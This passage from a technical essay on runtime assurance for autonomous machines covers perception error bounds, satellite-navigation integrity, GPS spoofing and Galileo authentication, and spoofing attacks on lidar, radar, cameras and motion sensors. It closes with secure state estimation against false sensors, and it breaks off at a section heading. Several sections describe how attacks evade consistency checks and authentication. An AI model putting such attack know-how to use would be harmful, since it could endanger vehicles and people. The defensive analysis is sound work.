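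The method distinguished these cases perfectly, but the changes were large, and Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes that they could not classify. Their overall figure is the median across states, so up to half the states could fit worse than it suggests. The method also requires data from the new environment labeled with the true states, which a machine that has just driven into fog doesn't have.

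### Fog, a horse and a printed pattern

Fog reduces contrast. If a black edge turns mid-grey, its pixels change by half the brightness range, about 24 times the limit in the runway test. This exceeds ε, so a proof about small changes to the clear image doesn't apply. GUARDIAN could treat the foggy image as genuine, since nobody tampered with it, but then the error bound e has to hold in fog. With a perception contract, fog breaks conformance, as it did in the 12 driving scenarios that the correction could not fix. With conformal prediction, fog breaks exchangeability unless it appears in the calibration images as often as it occurs in operation.

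Monitors can catch some bad estimates before they reach a checker. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses a network that estimates its own uncertainty, and rejects faulty outputs with a consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that look for objects that disappear and reappear between frames. These monitors cannot detect an object that the network misses in every frame.

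Suppose a horse is standing on the track, the network has never seen one, and it reports 50 clear metres. A verifier may find that it reports about 50 metres for every similar image too, which gives a narrow enclosure around a wrong answer. The premise that fails is again e. For a perception contract, the light and fog may be well within the approved range while conformance fails, because the range never mentioned animals. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the environmental factors that matter, and nobody can be sure the list is complete. (The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection to guaranteed-safe AI concerns novel situations like this.)

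Conformal prediction requires the calibration images and the service images to be exchangeable, and they are not if calibration took place on a fenced test track where no horse could appear. If horses instead appear in one image in 100,000, both in calibration and in service, every premise of the method holds, even though a calibration set of 999 images will probably contain no horses. The cart can still hit a horse, and the error counts as part of the 1 per cent that the guarantee allows.

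Finally, an attacker who has studied the network fixes a printed pattern to a wall beside the track to make the obstacle ahead look further away. The pattern covers only a few pixels but can change them by the whole brightness range, so it exceeds the limit ε. Raising ε to 1 would make the bound useless, because it would admit every possible image. A verifier could allow unlimited changes within one small patch of the image, but the proof would then assume a maximum size for the pattern. Perception contracts fail because engineers measured conformance on random samples, whereas the attacker searches for the exceptions, which remain even at 99.99 per cent conformance. Exchangeability also fails, because the attacker designs the new image to have a larger error than any in the calibration set.

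## Satellite positioning: quantified error, spoofing and signal authentication

An airliner descending through cloud relies on an estimate of its own position, and nobody on board can see how wrong that estimate is. Civil aviation therefore sets a bound on the error and states the chance that the bound is wrong. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, published its method for doing this with corrected satellite positions in 2002. This method is a working example of the kind of premise that a certified command needs.

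Each positioning satellite broadcasts a timed signal and data about its orbit and clock. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and converts the travel time into a distance. It must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a small timing error causes a large position error.

### Four numbers for one landing approach

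Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines the four quantities that make up navigation integrity. The figures below come from *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on integrity monitoring, and are for LPV-200 approaches. In these, satellite positioning guides the aircraft sideways and vertically until it is about 200 feet above the runway.

- The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without a warning. For LPV-200 it is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally.
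- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning. Here it is 6 seconds.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no timely warning follows. It must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach.
- The protection level is a bound on the error that the receiver calculates for itself, such that the error exceeds it no more often than the integrity risk allows.

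The standard sets the first three in advance for each operation. An aircraft cruising far from any airport may have an alert limit of 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres).

The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit because its actual error is unknown. If the protection level is larger, the approach is unavailable and the crew must use another landing aid or go elsewhere. Similarly, a checker rejects a command that it can't prove safe for every state in an enclosure.

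### From a standard deviation to a protection level

LPV-200 uses an augmentation system, such as Europe's EGNOS. Ground stations at known positions measure the errors in the satellite signals, and the system broadcasts corrections along with figures for the uncertainty that remains. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, explain how the receiver turns those figures into a vertical protection level:

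VPL = K × √(S₁²σ₁² + S₂²σ₂² + … + S_N²σ_N²)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the distance to satellite i. Sᵢ, which depends on where the satellites are in the sky, is how strongly that error affects the calculated height. The square root is therefore the standard deviation of the height error, and K scales it up to the required level of risk.

The standard sets K at 5.33 for vertical guidance. ICAO assigns a risk of 1 in 10 million per approach to vertical errors caused by ordinary noise, and most of the remaining integrity risk to ground system failures. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the probability of one exceeding 5.33 standard deviations in either direction is 1 in 10 million.

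This treats the whole approach as a single draw from the bell curve. Roturier and colleagues justify this by noting that the errors change slowly. They treat two errors as independent only if they are at least 360 seconds apart, and an approach lasts about 150 seconds. The risk at each instant therefore doesn't add up over the approach, whereas it could for the filters that work on beliefs.

Suppose the standard deviation of the height error is 4 metres. The protection level is 5.33 × 4 = 21.3 metres, which is within the 35-metre limit, so the aircraft may fly the approach. If poor satellite geometry raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level becomes 37.3 metres and the approach is unavailable, even though the aircraft's actual height error may be half a metre in both cases. The approach becomes unavailable when the standard deviation exceeds 35 ÷ 5.33, or just under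 6.6 metres.

In aviation's terms, an error of 25 metres with a protection level of 21.3 metres would be "misleading information", because the error exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit. An error of 40 metres would be "hazardously misleading" because it exceeds the alert limit too.

This calculation again assumes that errors follow a bell curve more than five standard deviations from the mean, and real errors may also have a nonzero mean. Engineers therefore inflate each σ until a bell curve covers the real distribution, including its tails. Ordinary errors are much smaller than the inflated figures imply. For LPV-200, 95 per cent of vertical errors must be below 4 metres. According to Roturier and colleagues, ICAO's experts looked for a general method of inflating σ that would keep the combined bound valid, but did not find one. In 2000 they left it to the designers of each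 system to show that their figures met the requirement.

### Checking the satellites against one another

A receiver can also look for faults without help from the ground, using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). With more than four satellites in view, it has more measurements than unknowns, so it can test whether the measurements agree. The residuals are the differences between the measured distances and those expected at the calculated position, and large residuals indicate a fault.

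*Advanced RAIM* illustrates the test with two measurements of a single unknown position, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. If the measurements are 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5, but they are suspiciously far apart. Their difference divided by √2 should also be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the true position is. Here it is about 7, which noise would almost never produce.

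The designer must choose the threshold at which the receiver raises an alarm. A threshold of 3 would catch fairly small faults but cause a false alarm about once in every 370 independent tests. A threshold of 5 would cause one about once in every 1.7 million tests but miss more faults. ICAO limits interruptions as well as undetected errors. For LPV-200, the chance of losing the service must be no more than 8 in a million in any 15 seconds, so designers can't set the threshold so low that false alarms interrupt the service more often than this.

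When two sensors disagree, as with the two angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX, their readings aren't enough to tell which one is wrong. A third reading is enough if only one sensor is faulty, because only leaving out the faulty reading gives two that agree. A positioning receiver does the same with satellites. It calculates its position from all of them, then again without a suspect satellite, and raises an alarm if the two positions are too far apart. It generally needs five satellites to detect a single fault and six to identify and exclude the faulty one.

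Suppose the true position is 0 and both readings are 10. The readings agree, so the test statistic is zero, but the estimate is off by 10.

### The premise that spoofing breaks

Integrity calculations handle this problem by assigning probabilities to faults. The textbook divides faults into narrow faults, which affect satellites independently, and wide faults, which affect several satellites in one constellation at once. A runaway satellite clock is a narrow fault. Wide faults are rarer, but Russia's GLONASS system has had two. In one, the satellites were split between two time references. At worst, a wide fault can shift the calculated position by any amount while the measurements still agree with one another.

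The total integrity risk is a sum over all the faults on the list:

risk = Σ (probability of the fault) × (probability of a dangerous error without an alarm, given the fault)

A fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000 that escapes detection once in 1,000 cases adds 1 in 100 million to the probability of an undetected fault. A check within one constellation may miss a constellation-wide fault, but comparison with another constellation can reveal it. Aviation risk calculations neglect wide faults that span constellations because they are so unlikely.

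A spoofer can deliberately create a position error that leaves the residuals looking normal if its false signals imitate every satellite in view, from every constellation the receiver uses, and all fit the same false position. In the linear model that receivers use, the measurements are y = Gx + n, where x is the position and clock error, G describes the satellite geometry and n is noise. Measurements that match a displaced position x + d have the form G(x + d) + n, so the estimate moves by d and the residuals don't change.

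The protection level may not change either, because the receiver calculates it from the satellite geometry and the expected errors. Suppose the aircraft with a protection level of 21.3 metres receives consistent false signals that make its estimated height 100 metres too great. The receiver still reports 21.3 metres, and the approach still counts as available.

Adding spoofing to the list of faults would not help much, since residual tests alone would miss a perfectly consistent attack almost every time. The risk from such attacks would therefore roughly equal the probability that one occurs. The total risk would stay within 2 in 10 million only if attacks affected no more than one approach in 5 million, even with no other faults. As with an attack on the cart, calibration can't establish the probability of an attack, which can change overnight if a war starts nearby.

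### Demonstrations and incidents

Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated the danger in two trials with the cooperation of the vehicles' owners. In 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, false GPS signals made a hovering helicopter drone descend to correct a climb that wasn't happening, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The next year, the group's false signals led the crew of a yacht in the Mediterranean to steer off course while the ship's display showed them on course, and no alarm sounded. In both trials the controls responded appropriately to a false state, as the software did in several of the accidents described earlier.

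Spoofing has since become routine in some regions. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) said that a growing number of navigation users, including in civil aviation, had position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without noticing. It named the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. Errors that large far exceed even the 7.4-kilometre limit for cruising flight. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, and analysts who examined its broadcast positions suspected interference with satellite navigation. Broadcast positions can show that a ship's position data were wrong, but not how much the crew relied on them.

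Unlike spoofing, jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver usually loses its position and reports that it has none. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA Info Note* says that very large numbers of jamming incidents are reported, nearly all caused by "privacy protection devices", which are illegal in most countries, while reports of spoofing are less frequent. Jamming leaves a checker without a state estimate, so the checker can refuse the command and start the backup, whereas a spoofed receiver still supplies an estimate, which may pass every test.

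### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Civil satellite signals have traditionally carried no proof of origin. Galileo, the European Union's positioning system, now adds one through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which protects the navigation message, the broadcast data about each satellite's orbit and clock. *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025) describes it as the first civil authentication capability of its kind.

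Galileo's OSNMA attaches short codes called tags to the navigation data. It computes each tag from the data and a secret key, so the tag no longer matches if the data is changed. Tags are short enough to send over the slow satellite link, where OSNMA has room for 40 bits every two seconds. Anyone who has the key to check a tag can also use it to forge one, and millions of receivers need to check tags. Galileo therefore keeps each key secret until receivers have collected the tags made with it.

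The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set out what the receiver has to do:

1. It stores the navigation data and the tag.
2. It waits for the satellites to broadcast the key. For ordinary tags, this starts 30 seconds after the end of the tag.
3. It checks that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which a one-way function turns each key into the one released before it. The receiver applies the function until it reaches a key it already trusts. The starting point is a root key with a digital signature, which the receiver verifies with Galileo's public key.
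4. It recomputes the tag from the stored data and the new key. If the result matches the stored tag, the data are authentic.

The one-way function can't be reversed, so knowing the current keys doesn't reveal future ones. The receiver must verify at least 40 tag bits for each set of data, and a random guess would match them about once in a trillion attempts. Only some of the satellites transmit OSNMA data at any given time, but their tags also cover the navigation data of the others.

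### Why the receiver needs a clock it can trust

Delayed key release works only if the receiver knows that the tag arrived before the key became public. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) notes that once a key is public, anyone can forge the earlier material that depends on it. Suppose a key became public at 12:00:30. The receiver should reject a forged message that arrives at 12:01:00, because anyone could have used the key by then. A receiver whose clock is a minute slow would record the arrival as 12:00:00 and accept the message.

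The guidelines therefore require the receiver's clock to be within 15 seconds of Galileo's time, half the 30-second delay. Galileo also sends "slow" tags, whose keys it releases after a further five minutes. A receiver can use these if its clock is within 165 seconds of Galileo's time. If it can't guarantee that, it must not use OSNMA.

The receiver has to get the time from a source other than the signals it is checking. A phone or a connected car can get it over a secure internet link, usually to within tens of milliseconds. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) points out that aircraft may not always have such a link and may depend on a stable onboard clock that technicians set during maintenance. Using an onboard clock is practical because one that drifts by one part in a million takes nearly six months to be off by 15 seconds. But an attacker can delay the messages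 that set the clock, so the synchronisation also needs protection. Resetting the clock from Galileo's own authenticated data is risky too, because the time the receiver calculates from those data is not itself authenticated.

### A genuine message and a false position

A receiver calculates its position from the navigation message and the arrival times of the signals, but OSNMA authenticates only the message. The European Union's guidelines state that a position calculated with unverified distances "cannot be considered authenticated", even if all the navigation data are authenticated.

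For example, an attacker can receive genuine satellite signals and retransmit them to the victim after a short delay. The message, tag and key are all authentic, but the delay changes the measured distance. A delay of a ten-thousandth of a second adds 30 kilometres. The clock check described above is designed to detect forged tags and allows errors of up to 15 seconds, in which light travels 4.5 million kilometres, so it is far too coarse to detect false distances. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, a 2025 paper, lists several kinds of replay that still threaten receivers using OSNMA.

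OSNMA has the same limit as the cart's signed rangefinder, but it makes spoofing harder because an attacker cannot invent navigation data and must use what Galileo actually broadcasts. Receivers can also use the unpredictability of the tags when testing for replay.

### What is in service

Galileo's OSNMA service was declared operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reported growing use in professional receivers, including the tachographs in new lorries and buses. It also said that the service lets systems identify navigation data that fail authentication, but doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

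The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits OSNMA to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. The document does not guarantee that a position calculated by a compatible receiver is authentic. A checker that relied on OSNMA alone to let a heavy machine move would not comply with these terms.

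Galileo's next step is the Signal Authentication Service, which will authenticate the distance measurement as well. The satellites encrypt the rapid timing code on one of Galileo's signals. A receiver records the signal, then uses keys released later to decrypt the matching stretches of code and measure its distance from the satellite. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began in December 2025, and almost the whole constellation was due to carry the encrypted signal during 2026. As of July 2026, the service was not yet available.

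The American counterpart is Chimera, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for a civil GPS signal. It would sign the navigation message and insert small markers into the timing code at places that nobody can work out until a key is released later. A receiver that recorded the signal could then check for the markers. Chimera has been experimental, and NTS-3, a test satellite launched in August 2025, was built partly to try it out. The Galileo programme plans to help sooner by extending OSNMA to authenticate ordinary GPS navigation data.

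Authenticating the code prevents an attacker from generating a convincing signal in advance, but a delayed copy of a genuine signal also contains the right code. To detect the copy, the receiver needs an independent estimate of its own position or of when the signal should have arrived. Both systems also verify signals some time after they arrive. The delay matters little for orbit data, which stay useful for much longer than 30 seconds, but a cart that needs a new command every quarter of a second can't wait for its latest position to be verified.

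### What inertial sensors add

The OSNMA guidelines suggest further safeguards. A receiver can check for abnormal signal strength or sudden jumps in its clock, and it can use several antennas to detect when signals supposedly from different satellites all come from one direction. It can also compare its satellite-derived position with data from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. Adding up those measurements from a known starting point gives a position without radio signals, so false satellite signals can't alter it directly.

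The inertial estimate gets worse with time. An accelerometer with a constant error b produces a position error of about ½bt² after t seconds. For an accelerometer error of 0.001 m/s², the position error is 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten minutes. If the aircraft's starting position and speed were known perfectly, the position error would stay within LPV-200's 40-metre horizontal limit for about 4 minutes 40 seconds, which is longer than the approach takes.

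Inertial sensors are therefore good at exposing a sudden jump. If the satellite position moves 100 metres sideways in a second and the accelerometers register nothing, the receiver can reject it. A gradual shift is harder to detect. At 0.1 metres per second, false signals would move the position by 60 metres in ten minutes, and accelerometer error alone could easily produce a discrepancy of that size. Navigation software often uses satellite positions to correct inertial drift, so a slow attack can also corrupt the inertial estimate that should have exposed it. After an hour of false signals, a vehicle may have no trustworthy starting point left to compare them with.

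## Deceiving lidar, radar, cameras and motion sensors

Sound can deceive the accelerometers that help to expose a false satellite position. Inside the chip, a tiny mass hangs on springs, and circuits measure how far it moves when the vehicle speeds up or slows down. A loud tone at the mass's natural frequency makes it move as well. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of acoustic attacks on virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, treats the result as a sum:

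measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × acoustic acceleration

where A allows for the sound that is lost on the way to the sensor. The electronics receive only the total. They sample it at intervals and convert each sample into a number, and the sampling can make a rapid vibration look like a steady push, much as a film can make a spinning wheel seem to stand still. A steady false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² would shift the estimated position by 180 metres in a minute.

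Like the cart's rangefinder, a lidar may accept a false light pulse as an echo, and a radar may do the same with a false radio signal. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, point out that the attacker needs no physical contact with the sensor and doesn't interfere with its digital processing or transmission. Encrypting or signing the output doesn't help, because the false signal arrives before the sensor produces any digital data.

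### Sound that a sensor reads as movement

*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes the first demonstration of this weakness. Researchers aimed sound at the gyroscope, the rotation sensor, of a drone they had built. The sound could incapacitate the drone, but the researchers couldn't steer it. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), later experiments on virtual-reality headsets and self-balancing vehicles gave the attacker some control, and further work made that control much finer.

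In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) doubt that such attacks would be reliable outside the laboratory. The attack source has to be close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it, and background noise or a different mounting can spoil the effect. Some drone flight controllers also carry several motion sensors with different natural frequencies, a defence that assumes the attacker can't disturb all of them at once.

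### Lidar, from the bench to a moving car

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and builds a cloud of points from the echoes. Cao and colleagues tried to add a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of a car. On the bench, their equipment could place false points only within a strip 8 degrees wide. None of the simple shapes they tried fooled the object detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They then used their knowledge of the detector's neural network to search for arrangements of points that it would mistake for an obstacle, and succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. They tested the effect on driving only in Apollo's simulator, where the false obstacles made a moving car brake suddenly and prevented a car stopped at a red light from ever setting off.

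In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used improved equipment to inject over 6,000 false points, enough to draw a complete car without exploiting any flaw in the detector. But when they tried to draw a chosen shape on seven lidars, they succeeded on only one, an older model that nearly all the earlier studies had used. The newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars.

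The same team also hid real objects from many newer lidars by flooding the sensors with pulses, which replace the genuine echoes with randomly scattered points. In an outdoor test, this attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for over ten seconds.

Earlier attempts on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the attack at 60 km/h on a private road, using a roadside device. The car had a newer lidar with random pulse timing. The attack hid a pedestrian from the car's detector with a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A person was driving, so the attack affected only the detector's output and not the car's motion.

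They also tested a lidar with coded pulses. At 60 km/h and more than 50 metres from the pedestrian, the attack worked every time, while the detector always found the pedestrian when there was no attack. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack, so the attack's success rates of 50 to 87 per cent at that range are hard to interpret.

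In separate tests, the attack fooled a whole vehicle. A small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system, approached an inflatable model car at up to 5 km/h. It stopped 7 metres short without the attack, but drove into the model when the attack hid it. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there until the attack ended. Both tests used an older lidar. The team expects the same result at higher speeds, which is plausible given the detector tests, but had no track to test this. They also acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

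Electromagnetic interference, like light, can disturb a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used it to hide objects from a lidar on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The success rate was above 80 per cent, but the attacker had to be within 4 metres.

### Radar targets that obey the laws of motion

Car radars measure distance and speed, so a mismatch between the two might expose a false target. A target with a closing speed of 10 m/s, for example, should get 10 metres nearer each second. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built a proof-of-concept device that controls both measurements together. It made a radar detect a vehicle that seemed to make an emergency stop or accelerate, while keeping distance and speed consistent. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports making automotive-grade radars detect false moving objects and miss real ones.

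The results on radar spoofing concern what the radar reported, not how a car responded. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) says experiments with a Tesla Model S confirmed that radar spoofing is feasible in the real world. Zhang and colleagues note that distance weakens the false signal and that the attacker may have to keep up a precise sequence of signals. One defence is to vary the radar's frequencies at random, which assumes that the attacker can't predict or follow them.

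### Stickers on road signs

An attacker can print a pattern that makes a neural network miss a road sign. Most tests of such patterns have used researchers' own networks, but Wang, Xie and colleagues tested them on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). They reproduced three published methods, stuck the patterns on stop signs and speed-limit signs, and drove past at 5 mph in good light.

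The patterns had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The other two combinations worked in all three attempts, but both involved stop signs and the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so they don't show how a self-driving car would have behaved.

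One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car must therefore work every time the camera could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to be accepted only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a pattern that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance would hide the sign throughout on only 35 per cent of approaches. With the same ten chances, a fake sign that the car accepts only 10 per cent of the time would enter its memory on 65 per cent of approaches.

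Wang and colleagues designed their patterns on publicly available networks, without access to the cars' software. An attacker who bought the same model of car and tested patterns on it might do better.

### How realistic the attacks are

Zhang and colleagues argue that fooling one component does not show that an attack can cause harm, because later stages of the software, such as sign memory, may correct the error. Later stages can also make an error worse. According to the survey, it is difficult to place a false car within 5 metres of a modern lidar. A false car further away is easier to create, and if it moves, the traffic prediction software may expect it to cut in and brake hard.

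Detector results can overstate or understate the risk of a crash, as a simulation by Sato and Hayakawa's team shows. A car running Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a parked car while the attack hid the parked car. Random pulse timing had reduced the attack's success against detectors by 35 per cent on average, but when the attack began 18 metres or more away, the car still crashed in all ten trials at each distance. With coded pulses, the attack could still fool Apollo's detector up to 32 per cent of the time, but the car never crashed, probably because the software that tracks objects between frames made up for the missed detections.

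That second result does not establish that coded pulses make a lidar safe. Two years later, the team's improved attack removed at least 96 per cent of the points within a 20-degree-wide area on two lidars with coded pulses, including the model on which the simulation was based. A failed attack therefore gives a checker no lasting bound on the error, because attackers can improve their equipment.

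### Random timing and coded pulses

Random timing depends on the attacker being unable to predict when the lidar will send its next pulse. A 10-nanosecond error puts a false point 1.5 metres from where the attacker intended, so a false car breaks up into scattered points. Sato and Hayakawa's team simulated the effect on five detectors trained on the same data. False cars fooled the detectors 80 to 100 per cent of the time without random timing, but the average fell to between 16 and 34 per cent with it.

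The benefit depended heavily on the detector's training. When the team trained one of these designs on two other datasets, false cars still fooled it an average of 90 per cent of the time with one and 100 per cent with the other. Those versions could recognise a car from only ten points, which made them harder to blind but also quick to accept scattered points. Designers face the same choice as with the landers and airliners, because a detector that rarely misses a real obstacle is more likely to report one that isn't there.

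Random timing also does not stop an attacker who waits for each pulse and sends it back late. This method can't create an object nearer than the attacker's own device, so it is less useful for making a car brake. It could still make the cart's gap look too long if the attacker also hid the real echo.

Coded pulses assume that the attacker can't match the code. The codes in current lidars are simple, and a dense enough stream of pulses sometimes matches them by chance. In the same simulations, a code reduced the success of removal attacks by 63 per cent on average but that of false cars by only 3 per cent. A longer code needs more pulses for each measurement, and the lidar must share a fixed amount of light between them to protect people's eyes. With N pulses, the range falls by a factor of about √N, so a code of four pulses would halve it. (Challenge–response tests, which also rely on a signal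 that the attacker can't predict, can be applied to other sensors.)

### Checks on whether a scene is plausible

Software can also look for objects that don't resemble real ones. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presents a lidar detector that reduced the average success rate of false objects from 80 to 2.3 per cent. According to Sato and Hayakawa's team, this defence relied on attackers being unable to inject enough points, precisely enough, to imitate a real object. Their own equipment could do so on the older lidar. The 2.3 per cent was therefore measured against the weaker attack equipment of 2020. Komissarov's device defeats a comparable check on radar, because its false distances and speeds are consistent with each other.

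Comparing successive scans makes a false object harder to sustain. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that adds simulated attacks to real driving data, tests detectors that combine several scans. But if an attack on such a detector lasts long enough, the false points become part of its memory and can affect later results.

Attacks that hide objects should be easier to notice because they leave an unusual random scatter of points. Sato and Suzuki's team suggests detecting this scatter and slowing down. A checker could apply a similar rule and treat any direction without a credible echo as unknown rather than clear. The attacker could still stop the machine, but could no longer get a dangerous command approved just by removing points. The rule would also stop the machine when rain or a dark surface weakened the echoes.

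### Combining different sensors

Designers who add a camera or radar to a lidar assume that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors consistently. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which such combinations resist attacks on a single sensor better. However, the software has to decide which sensor to rely on, and an attacker can exploit that decision. In one study they describe, the attackers manipulated only the lidar but chose the false points so that the lidar data overrode the camera data. In another, attackers spoofed satellite signals when the software relied on them most, and the estimated position drifted far enough to take the vehicle off the road.

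Extra sensors of the same kind may add little protection. Sato and Suzuki's team note that lidars on one car usually cover different areas to avoid interfering with one another, so an attacker may need to deceive only one of them to hide an object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) examines coordinated spoofing of two different kinds of sensor, a camera and a lidar.

A cautious checker treats an obstacle as real if any sensor reports it. An attacker can then hide an obstacle only by deceiving every sensor that would otherwise detect it, but can stop the machine by making just one sensor report an obstacle that isn't there.

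### True signals from a staged scene

The lidar was working correctly when the self-driving vehicle stopped for the inflatable car. An object of that shape and size was ahead, and the echoes came from the lidar's own pulses, so checks based on random timing or coded pulses would rightly have accepted them. The same is true of a dummy pedestrian. No defence inside the sensor can reject a staged scene, because the signal is genuine and only its interpretation by people or software is wrong.

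Stopping for a dummy is usually the safe response, but it lets anyone with a dummy stop the machine. An attacker can also exploit the software more subtly. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which objects placed around a parked car made a self-driving system brake hard because it predicted that the car would move.

A patterned sticker on a stop sign and a pattern projected onto the road are also staged scenes, because the camera records them accurately. A laser shone straight into the lens, however, is a false signal. The mirrors that *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses to deceive lidar are harder to classify. The lidar receives its own pulse and measures the length of its path correctly, but the software treats the path as straight and puts the object in the wrong place.

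Another kind of sensor can expose some staged scenes. If someone put up a large photograph of empty track in front of the cart, the camera might show a clear route, but the rangefinder would measure the distance to the board. An attacker can still design an object to get past this check. Zhang and colleagues describe one whose shape made the camera and lidar software miss it at the same time, although both sensors measured it correctly.

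## How many false sensors an estimate can survive

With enough sensors, software can recover the true state even when some readings are false. Suppose three thermometers hang in the same water tank. Two read 20 degrees and the third, which an attacker controls, reads 35. If at most one thermometer is false, the water must be at 20 degrees, because 35 would mean two were false. The answer is the same whatever number the attacker chooses.

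With only two thermometers, the software could not determine which was false. If the attacker controls two out of three, they can make both read 35, and the majority is wrong. Correcting for s false thermometers therefore takes at least 2s + 1 thermometers, so that the genuine ones always outnumber the false ones. Detecting an attack takes only s + 1, because one genuine reading is enough to cause a disagreement. Correction requires a known upper limit, s, on the number of false thermometers, but not knowledge of which ones are false.

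### When the sensors measure different things

Most machines measure several quantities, so their software can't simply take a majority vote among sensors. A system is observable if its readings over time fit only one state. A cart with a position sensor is observable, because two positions a moment apart also give its speed. If the cart had only a speed sensor, the readings would be the same anywhere on the track, so it would not be observable.

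Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the majority rule to such systems. Their attacker can make the false sensors report anything, but controls the same sensors throughout. They consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. Without noise, the state x and the readings y follow

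next x = Ax

y = Cx + e

where A describes the motion, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds. For a genuine sensor, e is always zero.

*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) defines a system as s-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any s sensors. Software can recover the state exactly despite any s false sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

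Suppose that the system stops being observable when it loses some set of 2s sensors. Then there are two different states, a and b, for which the remaining sensors give identical readings. The attacker can make half of the 2s sensors give the readings for a and the other half give those for b. The readings then fit both state a with the second half false and state b with the first half false. Each case involves s false sensors, so no software can determine the true state from the readings.

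Now suppose the system stays observable whichever 2s sensors it loses, and two states each explain the readings with at most s false sensors. Together, the two explanations involve at most 2s false sensors. The other sensors are genuine under both, so they would give the same readings in either state. Those sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

At least one sensor has to remain after the system loses 2s, so s is always less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of A and C reaches this limit, so numbers picked at random would practically never produce an exception. Real machines are not random, however, and some fall short of the limit. A cart with two position sensors and three speed sensors can't correct even one false sensor, although the limit for five sensors is two, because losing both position sensors leaves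 only speeds. If one position sensor reads 15 metres more than the other, the speed readings don't show which is right. More readings can't raise the number of correctable sensors once there are as many time steps as state variables.

Changing how the machine moves can let an estimate survive more false sensors. If a local controller with trustworthy measurements pulls the cart towards a fixed point, the cart's speed depends on its position, so a remote monitor can work out the position from the speed sensors too. Fawzi and colleagues show that this kind of feedback can raise the number of correctable sensors to the maximum, provided the controller can influence every part of the state.

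*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same 2s condition for a class of nonlinear systems. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) gives a corresponding condition for attackers who also falsify the commands sent to the actuators.

### Finding the genuine sensors

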